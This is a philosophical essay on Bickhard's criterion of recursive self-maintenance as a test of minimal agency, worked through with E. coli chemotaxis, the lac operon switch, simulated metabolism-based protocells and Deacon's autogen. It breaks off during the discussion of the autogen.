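There are two reasons to prefer Bickhard's description of *E. coli* as switching between swimming and tumbling over one that gives it a single process, a random walk with steps of varying length, much as a flame has a single process of burning that varies in height. First, a motor turns either one way or the other, and the cell moves quite differently in the two cases. Second, the cell has separate machinery for influencing the motors, which a mutation can disable while leaving the cell able to swim. A flame has no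 part that could be disabled so that it kept burning but stopped responding to its fuel supply.

Swimming and tumbling each help the cell only in some conditions. When the cell is heading up the gradient, swimming takes it to richer surroundings, and a tumble would waste a good heading. If it is heading down the gradient, swimming takes it away from those surroundings, so a tumble helps by changing its direction. In a well-stirred flask of broth, every direction is equally good, so steering does not help the cell survive.

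### How a swim could be false

Bickhard is interested in the bacterium mainly as the simplest case of representation. Swimming helps the cell only in the right kind of environment. Bickhard argues in *Interactive Knowing* that engaging in an activity therefore presupposes that such conditions hold. When the cell swims, its activity amounts to an implicit claim that swimming will help in this environment. The conditions are the content of the claim, which is true if they hold and false if they don't.

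On this account, nothing inside the cell has to stand for sugar. Bickhard separates *contact*, the internal difference that depends on the environment, from *content*, which is what the resulting activity presupposes. On his view, the fall in CheA's activity is only contact, so it depends on a rising sugar concentration without representing one.

Bickhard thinks this solves a problem for theories on which an internal state represents whatever it corresponds to. On those theories, a state represents correctly when the correspondence holds and represents nothing when it fails, so it can never be mistaken. Philosophers who favour correspondence have worked hard to explain how error is possible. Bickhard's account already allows for error, because the cell can keep swimming when the conditions that would make swimming useful are absent.

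It is less clear what "true" and "false" add to "works" and "doesn't work". A key turns in some locks and sticks in others, but we needn't say that using it in the wrong lock involves a false claim. Bickhard can reply that the bacterium, unlike the key, ceases to exist if too much goes wrong. But even if a failure affects whether the cell survives, it isn't obviously a falsehood. The content is also hard to specify, because Bickhard accepts that there is no limit to what an activity may presuppose. A useful swim depends on the attractant being nourishing, no poison being nearby, the motors not seizing up, and so on.

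Bickhard's texts differ in emphasis about how much the bacterium represents. *The interactivist model* counts any such activity as minimal representing, because it can fail to turn out as the system's organization anticipates. *Interactivism* traces representation to internal indications of which actions are currently possible. A bacterium hardly needs these, since a detected condition directly triggers a response. A frog needs them when two flies and a worm are within reach and a hawk's shadow passes over it, because it must select among several possible actions. A criterion of agency does not have to settle this difference, because recursive self-maintenance requires the cell to select a suitable process, whether or not the selection also represents something about the world.

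### Attractants that don't feed the cell

Richard Campbell's *A process-based model for an interactive ontology* (2009) develops Bickhard's ideas into a general metaphysics. (Bickhard took the example of the bacterium from a different Campbell, Donald.) As an example of bacterial error, Richard Campbell says that bacteria will swim up a gradient of saccharin, which doesn't nourish them. He cites no experiment for this, but there is good evidence for other cases of bacterial error.

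In a 1969 paper, Julius Adler concluded that *E. coli* has receptors that detect attractive chemicals directly, so the cells don't have to benefit from a chemical to swim towards it. He placed a thin tube containing a chemical in a suspension of bacteria and counted how many swam inside. Mutants that had lost almost all their ability to metabolize galactose still swam towards it. Normal cells also swam towards some compounds they could hardly use, and ignored others that they metabolized readily.

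The pulse experiments illustrate the same point. The experimenters used either aspartate, an amino acid that *E. coli* can metabolize, or α-methylaspartate, a similar compound that it can't. Berg presents a single response curve for both.

This is a problem for the claim that the bacterium switches according to its own needs. The switch depends on a proxy, the binding of certain molecules to receptors, and nothing in the chain from receptor to motor detects whether the cell is being fed. A cell can therefore keep swimming up a gradient of α-methylaspartate while it starves.

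Bickhard's definition can accommodate this, because it requires only switching that tends to turn on the right process in the right circumstances. Where *E. coli* normally lives, attractants are often food or a sign of food. But this defence depends on which surroundings we consider. The same cell could count as recursively self-maintenant in the gut but not in a dish containing only α-methylaspartate. Choosing the surroundings in which the receptors evolved would bring back the selection history that Bickhard wanted to do without. He would be more consistent if he accepted that recursive self-maintenance is relative to a range of environments, as self-maintenance already was for the flame.

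Bickhard and Campbell can also use Adler's useless attractants as the cases of error that a theory of representation needs. But swimming towards them counts as an error only if the cell's persistence sets the standard for getting things right. Even by that standard, some of the cases look too harmless to be mistakes. If there is no food anywhere in the dish, a cell that swims towards α-methylaspartate is no worse off than one that wanders. If the swim does take the cell away from food, the cell is in error by a standard that an observer can apply, but nothing in the receptor pathway applies it.

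Some of *E. coli*'s other senses are closer to its metabolism. Berg mentions one system that detects certain sugars as the cell transports them inside, and another that detects oxygen and other substances that can accept electrons in respiration. Some researchers have also simulated cells whose movement depends directly on their metabolism. But anyone who rests the case on these examples concedes that the receptor pathway, the standard illustration, falls short of what a self-maintaining switch should be. They also make the criterion stricter than the one Bickhard stated.

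A more general reply is that every switch depends on some proxy. No animal measures its chances of survival directly; animals rely on signals such as hunger, thirst and pain, which can go wrong, as they did for Ashby's girl at the stove. If proxies ruled out recursive self-maintenance, nothing would qualify. This seems right, but it means a system can meet the criterion without responding to its own condition, as long as what it does respond to goes with that condition often enough. *E. coli* can therefore still meet the criterion despite the objection, but meeting it requires less than acting on one's own needs.

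### Is this enough for agency?

Campbell thinks that bacteria perform actions in a minimal sense, which requires that the behaviour be directed at a goal, be able to go wrong, and belong to the organism as a whole. The third requirement is the easiest to grant, since the whole cell swims or tumbles, rather than any protein in it. Whether bacteria meet the second depends on whether the replies to Adler succeed.

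Whether *E. coli* meets the requirement of a goal is harder to judge. Campbell explains goals through control, in which one process has a reference condition and forces another to match it as closely as possible. *E. coli* has no reference concentration, because it adapts to whatever level it finds and then responds to further rises. The loop formed by CheR and CheB fits the definition best, since it keeps returning CheA's activity to the same level, but this is homeostasis of an internal signal, and a thermostat can do the same kind of thing. *E. coli* does have a goal in a looser sense that Campbell also allows, because its pattern of switching tends towards a certain result. He agrees that the bacterium knows nothing of this goal.

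Other writers disagree about what a bacterium's agency would require. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that agency doesn't presuppose cognition. If it did, bacteria would have to be treated either as mere automata or as creatures with full cognition, and he wants to avoid both. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, in *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, instead set a less demanding standard for cognition. They regard the sensorimotor system of *E. coli* as a functional counterpart of a nervous system, and count what it does as an elementary form of cognition.

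Campbell puts error detection one step above recursive self-maintenance. His example is a frog that flicks its tongue at a pebble. If the frog catches the pebble, it will feel surprise, or at least some discomfort, and even if it swallows the pebble, it won't have eaten. It learns only that this was not an opportunity to eat, and nothing about pebbles. Campbell offers no experiment on what a frog registers when this happens, but he distinguishes being in error from being able to detect it, since a system may be in error without having that ability. Bickhard makes the same distinction and says that only sufficiently complex organisms can detect their errors.

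*E. coli* falls partly on each side of this line. It responds in a limited way to the results of its own swimming, because it extends a run only if the run is bringing it more attractant. It has no comparable response when the attractant turns out to be useless. It may climb a gradient of α-methylaspartate, gain nothing, and climb the next one in the same way.

Marcin Miłkowski's 2025 reading of interactivism took a mechanistic perspective. A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what each part does, and how their organization produces the behaviour. If a bacterium is said to anticipate food, one can therefore ask which part does the anticipating. The methyl groups on its receptors carry a trace of recent conditions, and CheY carries a signal about current ones, but no part of the chemotaxis pathway holds an expectation of food that could turn out wrong. The anticipation that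 Bickhard attributes to the cell belongs to its organization as a whole, because the cell's activity works only if certain things happen next. A mechanist could reasonably ask for more than that before saying that the cell detects error.

Animals that learn from their errors rank higher still on Campbell's scale. A laboratory rat can learn that the blue bar delivers food and the red one doesn't, so it can weigh actions by their likely results, which Campbell says a frog can't do. He also draws on Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker, who describe a self-directed agent as an organism that increasingly shapes its own behaviour and learning. A hungry cheetah can't pick out suitable prey by any single signal. It has to consider cover, distance, the prey's speed, the risk of injury and its own remaining energy, and it gets better at this with experience. Many different hunts would meet its need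 for food, so no fixed routine defines success.

Campbell contrasts the cheetah with mosquitoes, which can rely on carbon dioxide to find their prey, and a mosquito doing this resembles *E. coli* following aspartate. If agency requires self-directedness, then mosquitoes probably aren't agents either, and neither are frogs if Campbell is right about them. That definition would be reasonable for someone interested in deliberation or responsibility, but it would group *E. coli* with the flame, which doesn't select anything, and the thermostat, which has nothing at stake in what it selects. It seems better to call *E. coli* a minimal agent, and to treat error detection and learning as abilities that some agents have and it mostly lacks.

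## The lac operon: how stable the switching machinery must be

*E. coli* switches between foods as well as between movements. When glucose and lactose are both available, it uses the glucose first and makes large amounts of the enzymes for lactose only once the glucose has run out. This change, called a diauxic shift, takes much longer than a tumble because the cell has to build new proteins before it can live on lactose.

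The switch is the lac operon, a stretch of DNA that François Jacob and Jacques Monod made famous in 1961 as a model of how cells turn genes on and off. Bickhard's 1993 definition left open how long a switch has to last, and the lac operon is a good case for this question because biologists know its parts well.

### How the cell changes sugars

An operon is a group of neighbouring genes that a cell copies into RNA together, as the first step in making the proteins they code for. Two of the three genes in the lac operon matter here. They code for β-galactosidase, which is an enzyme that breaks down lactose, and a permease, which is a membrane protein that lets lactose into the cell.

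A protein called the lac repressor attaches to the DNA beside these genes and blocks the copying. The block is slightly leaky, so even a cell that has never been exposed to lactose contains a little permease and β-galactosidase. When lactose appears, some enters through the permease, and β-galactosidase converts part of it into a related sugar, allolactose. Allolactose is an inducer, meaning it binds to the repressor and changes the repressor's shape so that it detaches from the DNA. The cell then makes more permease, which lets in more lactose, which yields more inducer.

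Glucose interferes with this in two ways. Copying is slow without a second protein, an activator, which attaches to the DNA only when it carries a small molecule called cyclic AMP. Cyclic AMP levels fall when the cell takes up glucose, so copying slows. Glucose uptake also makes the permease less active, so less lactose gets in.

| Glucose | Lactose | Repressor | Activator | Lactose enzymes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
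| Present | Absent | On the DNA | Off the DNA | Very few |
| Present | Present | Partly off | Off the DNA | Few |
| Absent | Absent | On the DNA | On the DNA | Very few |
| Absent | Present | Off the DNA | On the DNA | Many |

A cell has neither the space nor the energy to make every enzyme all the time, as Bich, Mossio and colleagues point out in *Biological regulation* (2015), so it needs a switch to select which ones to make. In Bickhard's terms, living on glucose and living on lactose are two self-maintaining processes, each suited to different conditions, and the repressor and activator differentiate those conditions.

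### Two stable states

The loop from permease to inducer and back to permease can hold the switch in place once it has moved. Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues (2004), in *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli*, measured this in single cells. They put a gene for a green fluorescent protein under the control of a lac promoter (the DNA sequence where copying starts), so that each cell glowed in proportion to its expression of the operon. A red protein indicated the activator's level of activity. Instead of lactose they used TMG, a similar molecule that enters through the permease and disables the repressor but that the cell can't metabolize. This let them vary the inducer without feeding the cells, which lived mainly on succinate.

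They grew some cells overnight with plenty of TMG, so the operon was fully on, and others without any, so it was off. They then moved both kinds into fresh media with set amounts of TMG and glucose, waited 20 hours, and measured about 1,000 cells from each population.

Without glucose, a population of initially off cells turned on fully only when TMG rose above 30 micromolar, and a population of initially on cells turned off fully only when it fell below 3. Between those concentrations, a cell's state depended on its history. At 18 micromolar, an initially off population became a mixture in which the on cells glowed over a hundred times more brightly than the rest, with hardly any cells at intermediate levels. The population average would have hidden this jump, because it would have risen smoothly with TMG.

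Adding up to 1 millimolar glucose raised both TMG thresholds. The glucose cut the operon's expression by 80% through the activator and the uptake of TMG by 35% through the permease. The feedback loop amplifies these fairly modest effects.

A feedback loop is not enough to produce two stable states, and a simple model indicates what else it takes. Let *x* be the amount of inducer inside the cell, in suitable units. Let ρ, the repression factor, be the operon's output when every repressor is disabled divided by its output when every repressor is working. If inducer molecules disable repressors in pairs, the output as a fraction of its maximum is roughly (1 + *x*²)/(ρ + *x*²), which is 1/ρ with no inducer and approaches 1 with a great deal of it. Inducer comes in at a rate proportional to this output and is lost at a rate proportional to *x*, so the cell is in a steady state when

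*x* = *k*(1 + *x*²)/(ρ + *x*²),

where *k* increases with the TMG outside. For two stable states, this equation needs three solutions, with an unstable one in the middle. That can happen only if a 1% rise in *x* somewhere raises the output by more than 1%. The largest such rise is 2(√ρ − 1)/(√ρ + 1) per cent, which exceeds 1 only when ρ is greater than 9.

The model that Ozbudak and colleagues used also has a critical value of nine, which they tested. In normal cells they found a repression factor of about 170. They then gave cells plasmids, small rings of DNA, with additional binding sites that took up some of the repressor. About four plasmids per cell lowered the factor to 50, and the cells still jumped between two states. About 25 plasmids lowered it to 5, and expression now rose smoothly with TMG.

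How much of this applies to lactose is uncertain. According to *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose* (2007), early studies found two stable states in cells growing on lactose plus glucose, but not in cells growing on lactose alone. Later work with fluorescent cells found two stable states only with TMG and succinate, and not in either lactose condition. A cell changing from glucose to lactose may therefore pass through intermediate levels of expression. The TMG experiments also illustrate self-maintenance poorly, because a cell that turns its operon fully on for TMG uses energy to make enzymes that bring it no food, much as *E. coli* will swim towards attractants it can't use.

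Recursive self-maintenance, however, doesn't require two stable states. A cell that changes gradually from one sugar to the other still switches between processes that use different enzymes. The difference in enzymes seems a better reason for counting two processes than a jump in expression, since extra binding sites can remove the jump without changing how the cell digests either sugar.

### The switch and its position

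In the range between the two thresholds, a cell's state can outlast the condition that produced it. Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner observed this in the 1950s. *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* explains that they identified a "maintenance" concentration of inducer at which cells keep whichever state they are in. Cells that already have permease take in enough TMG to stay on, and cells without it can't take in enough to switch on.

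The position of the switch persists here, which can be a drawback for self-maintenance. A cell whose switch stays on after the lactose has gone wastes protein, and one whose switch stays off when lactose is the only food starves. The position therefore has to change with conditions, while the machinery that sets it has to persist. That machinery consists of the repressor and activator, the genes that code for them, and the DNA sequences they bind to.

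According to Bickhard, differentiation and switching require this kind of machinery, which he calls an "infrastructure". Its processes must have a longer time scale than the switching, so that the mechanisms are "effectively stable relative to the processes of differentiation and switching". The mechanisms needn't be inert, since a cell's components are themselves slow processes. In his view, the organism organizes and maintains these components more than it constructs them.

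The repressor is stable only in this qualified sense. Bich and colleagues cite about four copies per cell. If a cell with four copies divided without making more, and each copy went to either daughter at random, a given daughter would have a 1 in 16 chance of receiving none. Further divisions would soon leave most descendants without a repressor. The cell has to keep making new copies for the switch to last longer than its individual molecules.

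Bickhard's wording requires the machinery to be stable only relative to the switching, which seems too weak. Machinery that lasted through one change of conditions but fell apart before the next would meet this requirement, yet it couldn't respond to the next change. A better requirement is that the machinery must work whenever conditions change in a way that calls for a different process, whether because it lasts a long time or because it is repaired.

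### A worked example

Suppose a system uses 1 unit of energy a minute to stay in existence. It has two processes and can run only one at a time. Process A brings in 3 units a minute in condition 1 and nothing in condition 2, and process B does the reverse. The conditions alternate every 30 minutes. The system can store at most 20 units, starts in condition 1 with a full store, and dies when the store is empty.

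With only process A, it easily survives the first 30 minutes. Its intake then stops and its store falls by 1 unit a minute, so it dies at minute 50. With both processes and a perfect switch, it gains 2 units a minute whenever its store has room, and it can survive indefinitely.

Now suppose the switch decays and jams at minute 40, while the system is running B in condition 2. Nothing goes wrong for the next 20 minutes, because B is the right process. At minute 60 condition 1 returns, B brings in nothing, and the system dies at minute 80. Any system whose switch jams in the right position will die 20 minutes after the next change, provided its store is full when the change comes.

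Between minutes 40 and 60, the jammed system takes in exactly as much energy as one with a working switch, and an observer could not tell them apart by watching which process each was running. To find out whether a system is recursively self-maintenant, an observer has to watch it as conditions change or examine the switch.

Suppose instead that the system continually rebuilds its switch, which uses 0.5 units a minute. It still gains 1.5 units a minute when it runs the right process. With the wrong process running, however, it loses 1.5 units a minute, and a full store lasts 13 minutes and 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes, so the system has less time to switch. If repairs used 2 units a minute, it would gain nothing even with the right process running and could not refill its store after a slow response. An outside mechanic could repair the switch without drawing on the system's store, which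 would bring the gain back up to 2 units a minute, but the system would then depend on the mechanic.

A system could also survive in this example without detecting anything, by running A and B in alternate minutes. Whatever the condition, it would gain 2 units in one minute and lose 1 in the next, for an average gain of 0.5 a minute. Surviving a change of conditions therefore does not prove selection. Blind alternation works here only because the right process is so productive. If that process yielded 1.8 units a minute instead of 3, the alternating system would lose an average of 0.1 units a minute and eventually die, while the system that rebuilt its switch would still gain 0.3.

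### Constraints that depend on one another

Writers on biological autonomy have a more general way of describing parts that last while other things change. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio, who gave the theory its formal statement in 2015, treat a constraint as something conserved on the time scale of the process it affects. Bich and colleagues, who include Mossio, give a definition in two parts. A material structure C is a constraint on a process P if, on the time scale characteristic of P,

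1. P leaves C locally unaffected, and
2. C makes an observable difference to how P goes.

An enzyme is the standard example of a constraint, since it speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. The lac repressor also fits, because it affects the copying of the operon without being used up. Individual repressor molecules are replaced over several generations, so they constrain copying but not processes that take days.

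Closure of constraints is an organization in which the constraints depend on one another for their production or upkeep. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes concentrated enough to work, and some of those enzymes produce the membrane's material. Energy and matter still flow through the cell, so only the dependence among the constraints is closed. In an ordinary feedback loop, such as a thermostat and a heater, the parts affect each other's activity but don't make or repair each other.

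In a closed organization, the rest of the system maintains the switch. But closure is a stronger condition than anything Bickhard requires, since self-maintenance in his sense needn't involve parts that produce or maintain one another.

### Regulation as control from a second level

A system can withstand a disturbance without a switch. Suppose an enzyme E carries out the first step in making a substance N, and N makes E less active by binding to it. Production then slows when N builds up and picks up when N runs short. Biologists call this allosteric feedback inhibition ("allosteric" because N binds at a different site from the one where E does its chemical work).

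Bich and colleagues count this as dynamic stability, not regulation. In dynamic stability, a disturbance spreads through a network and the parts adjust to one another until the network returns to its earlier steady state or settles into another. The whole network produces the response. Here, E is one of the steps in making N, and the amounts of everything involved depend directly on one another.

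They reserve "regulation" for second-order control, in which a separate subsystem acts on the processes that produce and maintain the cell. They set five requirements:

1. The cell itself produces the regulatory subsystem.
2. The subsystem is dynamically decoupled from what it regulates, meaning that it works at its own rate and its activity doesn't simply follow from how much of it the cell is making.
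3. A specific change inside or outside the cell sets it off, rather than a change in its own concentration.
4. It shifts the cell between different regimes that are already available.
5. The new regime can cope with the new conditions.

They argue that large systems need this kind of control. If a network responds only through many local adjustments, it takes longer to settle as it gets larger, and it may not settle in the most suitable state. A dedicated switch can select a working regime directly, whereas Ashby's homeostat had to try its settings blindly.

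The lac operon is one of their two main examples, along with chemotaxis. The cell makes the repressor and the activator, which respond when lactose arrives or glucose disappears, and the cell switches to a metabolism that suits the available sugar. The inducer changes the repressor's shape, so the repressor can respond without the cell making more or less of it. Bich and Bechtel (2022) later put more weight on measurement in *Control Mechanisms*, where they describe control as measuring suitable variables and acting on the results while remaining decoupled from basic metabolism.

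The plasmid experiments show that this decoupling has a limit. When Ozbudak and colleagues used plasmids to soak up repressor, an abrupt response became a smooth one, so the amount of free repressor does affect how the switch behaves. Bich and his colleagues could correctly reply that the amount of repressor still isn't the signal that lactose has arrived. But the switch's behavior is independent of the amount of free repressor only within a certain range, though that range appears to be wide. If the repression factor minus one is proportional to the amount of free repressor, as in the simple model above, a normal cell could lose about 95% of its free repressor before the two stable states disappeared. After that, it would still respond to the inducer, but gradually.

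Bich and his colleagues disagree with Bickhard about the first requirement. In his statement about infrastructure, Bickhard requires only that the switch be stable enough, so a system could qualify with a switch that somebody else had installed and serviced. Bich and his colleagues would not count that as biological regulation. They allow that, early in evolution, cells may have taken some components of a regulatory subsystem from their surroundings, as long as the mechanism as a whole originated within the cell.

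It is best to keep both versions and say which one a system meets. The weaker version is enough for recursive self-maintenance as Bickhard defines it. A system that meets the stronger version also maintains its ability to select through its own activity, and loses that ability if the activity fails.

Bich and colleagues distinguish agency from regulation in general, and speak of "adaptive agency" when regulation acts on functions involved in dealing with the surroundings, such as movement. Chemotaxis therefore qualifies more clearly than the lac operon, which mainly changes what happens inside the cell. Bickhard's definition doesn't include this distinction. If recursive self-maintenance were the only criterion for agency, a change of enzymes would count as much as a change of direction. Anyone who thinks that acting must involve doing something to the world will want to add that as a condition.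 But even that condition is hard to apply to the lac operon, because its permease takes in sugar, which is also a way of dealing with the surroundings.

### Does the answer depend on the time scale?

Stability and decoupling both come in degrees. Over seconds, a cell's permease is a fixed constraint on sugar uptake, but over hours it is a product of the lac operon. If a modeller can choose the timescale, the modeller also seems to decide what counts as a constraint, and so whether a cell is regulating itself or merely settling back after a disturbance.

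This worry applies to the lac operon. In a note, Bich and colleagues say that the input to a regulatory subsystem cannot directly be the concentration of metabolites, because the subsystem would then work at the same level as the network it controls. But allolactose is a metabolite, and an enzyme that the operon itself codes for produces it. One can treat the inducer as an outside signal over a few minutes, but over a few hours it is part of a loop that runs through the operon, as the experiments with TMG showed. On a strict reading of the note, their own example would not meet this condition.

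We can make the line firmer by asking what happens when a part stops working, a test that doesn't rely on a choice of time scale. Bich and his colleagues quote the philosopher William Bechtel, who requires that one be able to vary the controlling subsystem without disrupting the processes it controls. Mutants with no working repressor make the lactose enzymes all the time but can still digest lactose, whereas a cell without the enzyme E can't make N by that route.

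It does depend on how finely one divides the parts. A mutation can damage the site where N binds to E and leave the rest of the enzyme working, so the cell keeps making N without feedback. By Bechtel's test, that binding site looks like a small regulator. Bich and his colleagues call allosteric feedback a borderline case. They also note that it usually adjusts the rate of one pathway without moving the cell into a new regime. Bickhard's definition of recursive self-maintenance requires selection among different processes, so this difference matters more here than how strongly the selector is decoupled from those processes.

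Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, accepts that applying the theory involves choices but argues that this isn't a defect. He is replying to the philosopher Justin Garson's objection that theories of this kind are too liberal. Garson imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak continues partly because of this effect, but nobody would say that knocking out scientists is its biological function. Rider thinks such cases would matter more if closure were a strict definition of life or function. He treats it instead as a tool for building models, drawing on the biologist Richard Levins, who held that a model can't be general, realistic and precise all at once. Closure of constraints is very general, and others have to fill in the details for each use.

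On this reading, the choice of scale is one of those details. Rider gives the example of a red blood cell, which a researcher may treat as a stable constraint when studying the processes inside it, and as part of the flow when studying circulation. He also describes a model of breast tissue growing in a three-dimensional gel. Researchers specify several layers of constraints, such as mechanical forces and nutrient supply, and can then add or remove them to find out what each contributes. He would judge the theory by how well it guides such work.

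That is a reasonable standard for a research programme, but less satisfactory for a criterion of agency. Someone who asks whether a bacterium is an agent wants to know about the bacterium, not whether some useful models treat it as one. Garson's gas leak also remains a fair test of any proposed definition. It doesn't count against recursive self-maintenance, since the leak has nothing to select, but if it did, Rider's defence would not be available.

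A modeller has less freedom to decide how stable a switch must be than the objection assumes. In the worked example, conditions change every 30 minutes and a full store lasts 20 minutes. Someone who studied the system for only ten minutes at a time might classify a decaying switch as stable, but the system would still die if the switch had jammed by the next change. The relevant time scale depends on how often conditions change and how long the system can survive while running the wrong process. Still, real conditions change irregularly, and a worn switch may work some of the time. A switch can therefore be more or less adequate to its surroundings, and there may be no exact point at which it becomes too unreliable to count.

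## Protocells and the autogen: the simplest chemical candidates

*E. coli* steers and switches between foods using machinery that took a long time to evolve. If recursive self-maintenance required anything so elaborate, it could not help explain how the first agents arose. Theorists have proposed two simpler systems that might qualify. One is a simulated protocell, a minimal model of a cell whose movement depends directly on how well its metabolism is running. The other is the autogen, a hypothetical set of reacting molecules that builds its own shell.

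### A cell steered by its metabolism

The receptors that steer *E. coli* respond to certain chemicals whether or not those chemicals feed it. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated a cell with no receptors at all. A single reaction stands in for its whole metabolism:

M + E → C + W

M is raw material, E is a source of energy and W is waste. The product, C, catalyses the reaction that makes it, so the more C a cell has, the faster it makes more. C also breaks down, so a cell that runs short of M or E gradually loses its C.

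The cells live in a square 200 units wide and absorb M and E at their location. At each time step, a cell either runs in a straight line or tumbles, which means it stays in place and turns in a random direction. The probability of a tumble is proportional to the amount of C inside the cell. A cell with a 1 in 100 chance of tumbling runs for an average of 99 steps between tumbles, while a cell with a 1 in 2 chance runs for only one. A well-fed cell therefore stays roughly where it is, and a hungry one wanders until it finds food.

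When the researchers spread 100 simulated cells evenly over the square and put a source of food in one place, the cells gathered around it. Each cell stops when it reaches the food, and nothing in it depends on which way the food lies. Egbert and colleagues call this selective stopping, and report that a real bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, does something similar. Selective stopping is cruder than the method of *E. coli*, which makes longer runs when it is moving up a gradient.

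### New foods and poisons

Anything that affects the cell's metabolism also affects C, so the cell can respond usefully to chemicals it has no detector for. In one experiment, the cells began with plenty of food everywhere. Halfway through, the researchers added a metabolic poison that was most concentrated at one point. The cells near that point made less C, tumbled less and ran more, which carried them away.

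In another experiment, two corners of the square each had a different food, and cells gathered in both. The researchers then added a chemical that made one food useless. The cells left that corner but still gathered in the other.

Where a cell has been can also affect what attracts it. One version of the cell could use the food on the right of the square only after picking up a second compound from a strip on the left. Cells that had visited the strip gathered at the food, while the others ignored it. In a later paper, *Behavioral metabolution* (2012), Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo extended this by exposing cells to a compound that opened up a new metabolic pathway. They argue that the effect on the metabolism lets the cell evaluate something new immediately, without a receptor having to evolve first.

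The cells also coped with several influences at once. In the largest experiment, the supply of M increased in one direction, the supply of E increased at right angles to it, and there was a patch of poison. The 5,000 cells tended to end up where the combination of conditions let their metabolism run, rather than where either ingredient was most plentiful.

These results follow fairly directly from the way the researchers linked tumbling to C, but they show how much that one link can do. The link also has a drawback, because a cell in mediocre surroundings will stay in them. When a second food was available everywhere at a moderate concentration, it kept the cells tumbling, and they no longer gathered around the richer source. The microbiologists Gladys Alexandre and Igor Zhulin had reported the same effect in the bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, which supports the model as a description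 of real bacteria.

### Sensing food and sensing hunger

The 2010 paper argues that a metabolism-based cell has advantages over one that relies on receptors, but it doesn't simulate a receptor-based cell. Its example is a pair of compounds that are poisonous separately and nourishing together. A metabolism-based cell would approach the pair and avoid either compound alone, whereas a receptor-based cell would have to evolve special machinery to do so.

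Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, made the missing comparison by testing four ways of controlling a model cell's behaviour, after searching for the best settings of each. Two numbers describe each cell: its stock of metabolites and the amount of food around it, which its behaviour can raise or lower. The cell dies if its stock runs out and bursts if its stock grows too large. Because metabolites are needed to make more metabolites, a given amount of food may be enough for a cell with a large stock but too little for a cell with a small one.

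| What the cell responds to | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The food around it | Moves towards a fixed level of food | A cell with a small stock starves at that level |
| Its stock of metabolites | Seeks food when the stock is low and avoids it when high | It turns back too late and bursts |
| Changes in its stock | Seeks food when the stock is falling and avoids it when rising | It can settle very close to death |
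| Changes in its stock when the stock is low, and the food around it when the stock is high | Combines the first and third behaviours | It still dies from some starting points |

Cells with the combined behaviour survived from the most starting points, followed by cells that responded to changes in the stock, then those that responded only to food, then those that responded to the size of the stock. So a cell that acts on its own condition doesn't always do better than one that acts on a proxy. Egbert adds that receptors can detect traces of food too faint to affect the metabolism, and these traces may lead the cell to more food.

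The ranking depends partly on modelling choices. Egbert added the bursting rule so that growing as fast as possible would not be the best policy, and concedes that death by overfeeding may be rare or absent in modern bacteria. The combined behaviour was also easier to fit to the task because it had six adjustable settings, while the others had two. His more general point is safer. A cell's growth rate depends on both its stock and its food, so a simple rule that uses only one of them will sometimes produce the wrong response.

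Some evidence suggests that metabolism steers real bacteria. Julius Adler found that *E. coli* was not attracted to glycerol, which it metabolizes readily, but Zhulin and his collaborators later observed attraction at similar concentrations. Cells without most of the usual signalling pathway still show limited chemotaxis. Fumarate, an ordinary product of metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely, much as C does in the model. In 2010, Egbert and colleagues said that nobody had tested whether fumarate steers bacteria this way.

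### Two processes that make an autogen

Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the autogen as a model of how life could have begun. In *The transition from constraint to regulation at the origin of life*, Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi construct it from two processes common in nature. One is reciprocal catalysis, in which two molecules each speed up the production of the other. The other is self-assembly, in which molecules lock together into a shell, like the protein coat of a virus.

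Neither catalysis nor shell growth lasts long by itself. Catalysts drift apart after the reactions make them, and a growing shell uses up the shell molecules nearby. In an autogen, the catalytic reactions also produce the shell molecules. These are most plentiful where catalysis is fastest, so a shell tends to form there and trap the catalysts inside. Once the shell closes, no more raw material can reach the catalysts. The reactions stop, and so does the supply of shell molecules.

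If heat later breaks the shell open where there is raw material, the catalysts start working again and produce enough molecules to close it. The pieces may close separately, which gives two autogens. If the shell breaks where there is no raw material, the catalysts drift apart and the autogen is lost.

The autogen has about the simplest closure of constraints imaginable. The catalysts channel the reactions, the shell blocks diffusion, and each depends on the other for its production or upkeep. The simulated protocell has less closure because the programmers gave it a membrane.

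Deacon and colleagues claim that even this simple autogen has passed from constraint to regulation. They use "constraint" to mean a restriction on what can happen, which is either present or absent. Regulation has a target, so it can succeed or fail. They say the autogen's target is its closed form, because it tends to return to that form after a disturbance. No designer set this target, and the process that reaches it also repairs the autogen, whereas a thermostat does not repair itself.

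Returning to a form is probably not enough for regulation. A chipped crystal in a sufficiently concentrated solution grows its flat faces back, and few people would say that it regulates its shape. Unlike the crystal, the autogen makes the molecules it rebuilds itself from. That is a good reason to call it self-producing, but it doesn't give the autogen the separate regulatory subsystem that Bich and colleagues require.

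### A closed autogen does nothing

The closed autogen has a more basic problem under Bickhard's criterion because its chemistry has stopped. Deacon and colleagues say that it can persist indefinitely unless something disturbs it enough, which is energy-well stability. They note that the catalysts remain more concentrated inside the shell than outside, and call this a "formal" disequilibrium, but perfume is also more concentrated inside a stoppered bottle than outside it. Only an open autogen taking in raw material is clearly a far-from-equilibrium system, and its activity tends to end that condition.

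One could reply that the system is the whole cycle of opening and closing, and that what persists is the ability to repeat it. Deacon and colleagues come close to this when they say that closing restores the autogen's capacity to restore itself. But the autogen contributes to only half of the cycle. Something outside, such as heat, has to break the shell, and the closed autogen does no work to bring that about.

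### A shell that weakens near food

A simple autogen is as likely to break open in poor surroundings as in good ones. Deacon and colleagues therefore describe a conditional version, whose shell weakens as more molecules of raw material stick loosely to its outside. This makes the autogen more likely to open where it can rebuild itself.

To illustrate the benefit, suppose an autogen spends a fifth of its time near raw material. If its shell breaks at random, only 20% of the breaks will happen there. If the shell is nine times as likely to break near raw material, the proportion rises to 1.8/(1.8 + 0.8), or about 69%.

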